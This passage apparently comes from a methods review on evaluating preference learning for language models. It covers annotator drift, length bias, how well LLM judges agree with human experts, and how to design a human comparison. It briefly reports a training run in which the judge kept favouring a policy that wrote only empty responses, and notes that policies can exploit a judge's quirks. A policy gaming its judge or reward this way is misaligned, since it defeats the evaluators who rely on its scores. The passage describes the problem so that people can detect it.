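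People disagree with one another, and some of their answers may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If such labels affect each arm differently, a simulator with a single set of preferences can't predict which arm will perform better when trained on them.

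Fatigue changes an annotator's labels within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person who labelled 200 images, almost perfectly for about the first 120 and much less accurately after that. The researchers picked this case for its clear pattern, so it doesn't show how common such declines are. But *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which performance fell with session length, and one in which agreement between annotators fell from batch to batch. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such changes carry over into the reward model and the policy. It offers a way to audit for the problem but doesn't measure its size.

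Drift in labellers' standards over weeks is a particular problem when comparing offline and online arms. If people label all the offline pairs in the first week and the online pairs over six, any change in their standards affects only the online arm. Spreading the offline labelling over the same six weeks, and mixing pairs from all the arms in each session, removes this difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A simple way to do this is to repeat the same 50 pairs in every round and check whether the answers change.

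The same textbook lists a bias towards longer answers, which simulators can share. If annotators favour length and one arm's responses grow longer, that arm gains both in training and in the final test. Reports should therefore give each arm's average response length and a win rate that is either adjusted for length or calculated from pairs of similar length.

### One judge for training and testing

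Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to label the training pairs and to calculate the final win rates. This is valid within the simulation, where the simulator's preferences are the truth by definition, and the win rates show how efficiently each method learned them. But those preferences include quirks, such as a bias toward certain phrases, and the most label-efficient method may also be the quickest to learn these. Its lead could then shrink with real people.

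*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme case in which a run collapsed and the training judge still favoured a policy that wrote only empty responses. Average response length had already fallen from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates and to 4 after 300, so tracking it would have revealed the problem early.

A second judge helps only if its biases differ from the first judge's. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language-model judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, especially when the trained models are smaller. It also found that this bias is harder to detect on subjective questions. If a model is trained on labels from one version of GPT, testing it with another version may therefore provide little independent evidence.

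Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Across safety and political tasks, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small, and evaluating on more prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error.

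A judge's strictness affects comparisons between arms less, because a judge that is equally strict with both arms leaves the gap between them unchanged. Judges may still disagree about which arm is better, and reporting each judge's result separately shows whether they do.

### How well simulated preferences predict human ones

Recent comparisons of language-model judges with people give mixed results. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured how well such judges agreed with experts on suggestions for improving software interfaces, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 against the experts' majority view, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.59. Pairs of experts averaged 0.72.

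Agreement was lower in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where judges chose between research plans from a trained model and from the model it started as. That setup is closer to the comparisons discussed here. On 100 samples, Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the majority of three experts 50% of the time, which is chance level. A majority vote of three language models agreed with the experts' majority 69% of the time (±9 points). Newer models may do better, but expert preferences on tasks like this one seem harder to simulate than preferences in everyday chat.

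Moderate agreement can still produce the right ranking if the judge's errors are random. Suppose people prefer one arm 60% of the time, and a judge matches them on 70% of pairs regardless of which arm they prefer. The judge will then prefer that arm

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$$

of the time. The lead shrinks from 10 points to 4, and detecting it takes about six times as many judgements, but the order is correct. A judge that agrees with people more often could still reverse the order if its errors all favour the arm with longer answers.

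Checking the ranking directly is therefore more useful than measuring agreement alone. *DSArena* (2026), a platform where people compare data analyses by AI models, does this by having three language models judge 500 pairs that people have already voted on. It then fits one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each model's votes, and compares the orders. With only two arms, it's enough to check whether people and the judge pick the same winner by a similar margin.

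Asghari and colleagues, *Random Is Hard to Beat* and the protein experiment all used labels from simulated gold sources, so none of them tests whether the saving in labels holds when people supply them. Ziegler and colleagues gave their offline and online arms equal numbers of human labels, but they used PPO and a model from 2019. Their online arm had a clear lead on summaries but not on style tasks, which suggests that the size of the saving depends on the task.

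### A human test and a check on general abilities

A simulated experiment can narrow six arms down to two, which people then compare on new prompts. Detecting a 53–47 split takes about 2,200 judgements, while 500 are enough to reliably detect a split of about 56–44. The judgements should cover several runs of each arm, because 550 on each of four pairs of runs give more information about the methods than 2,200 on one pair.

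The annotators should come from the same population as the people who supplied the training labels but shouldn't be the same individuals, because an arm could then gain by learning one person's habits. They should see the responses in random order without knowing which arm wrote them. The simulated judge can score the same pairs, and its agreement with the annotators shows how far to trust its scores for the four arms that people didn't test.

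Win rates don't show whether a policy has lost abilities that the prompts didn't test. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, some policies lost accuracy on standard benchmarks while their win rates rose. Running a few such benchmarks before and after training uses no gold labels. Training doesn't always cause these losses: when Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on maths problems with six methods, the average score on three general reasoning tests stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. A drop of several points in one arm would therefore be a reason to read its responses before accepting its win rate.
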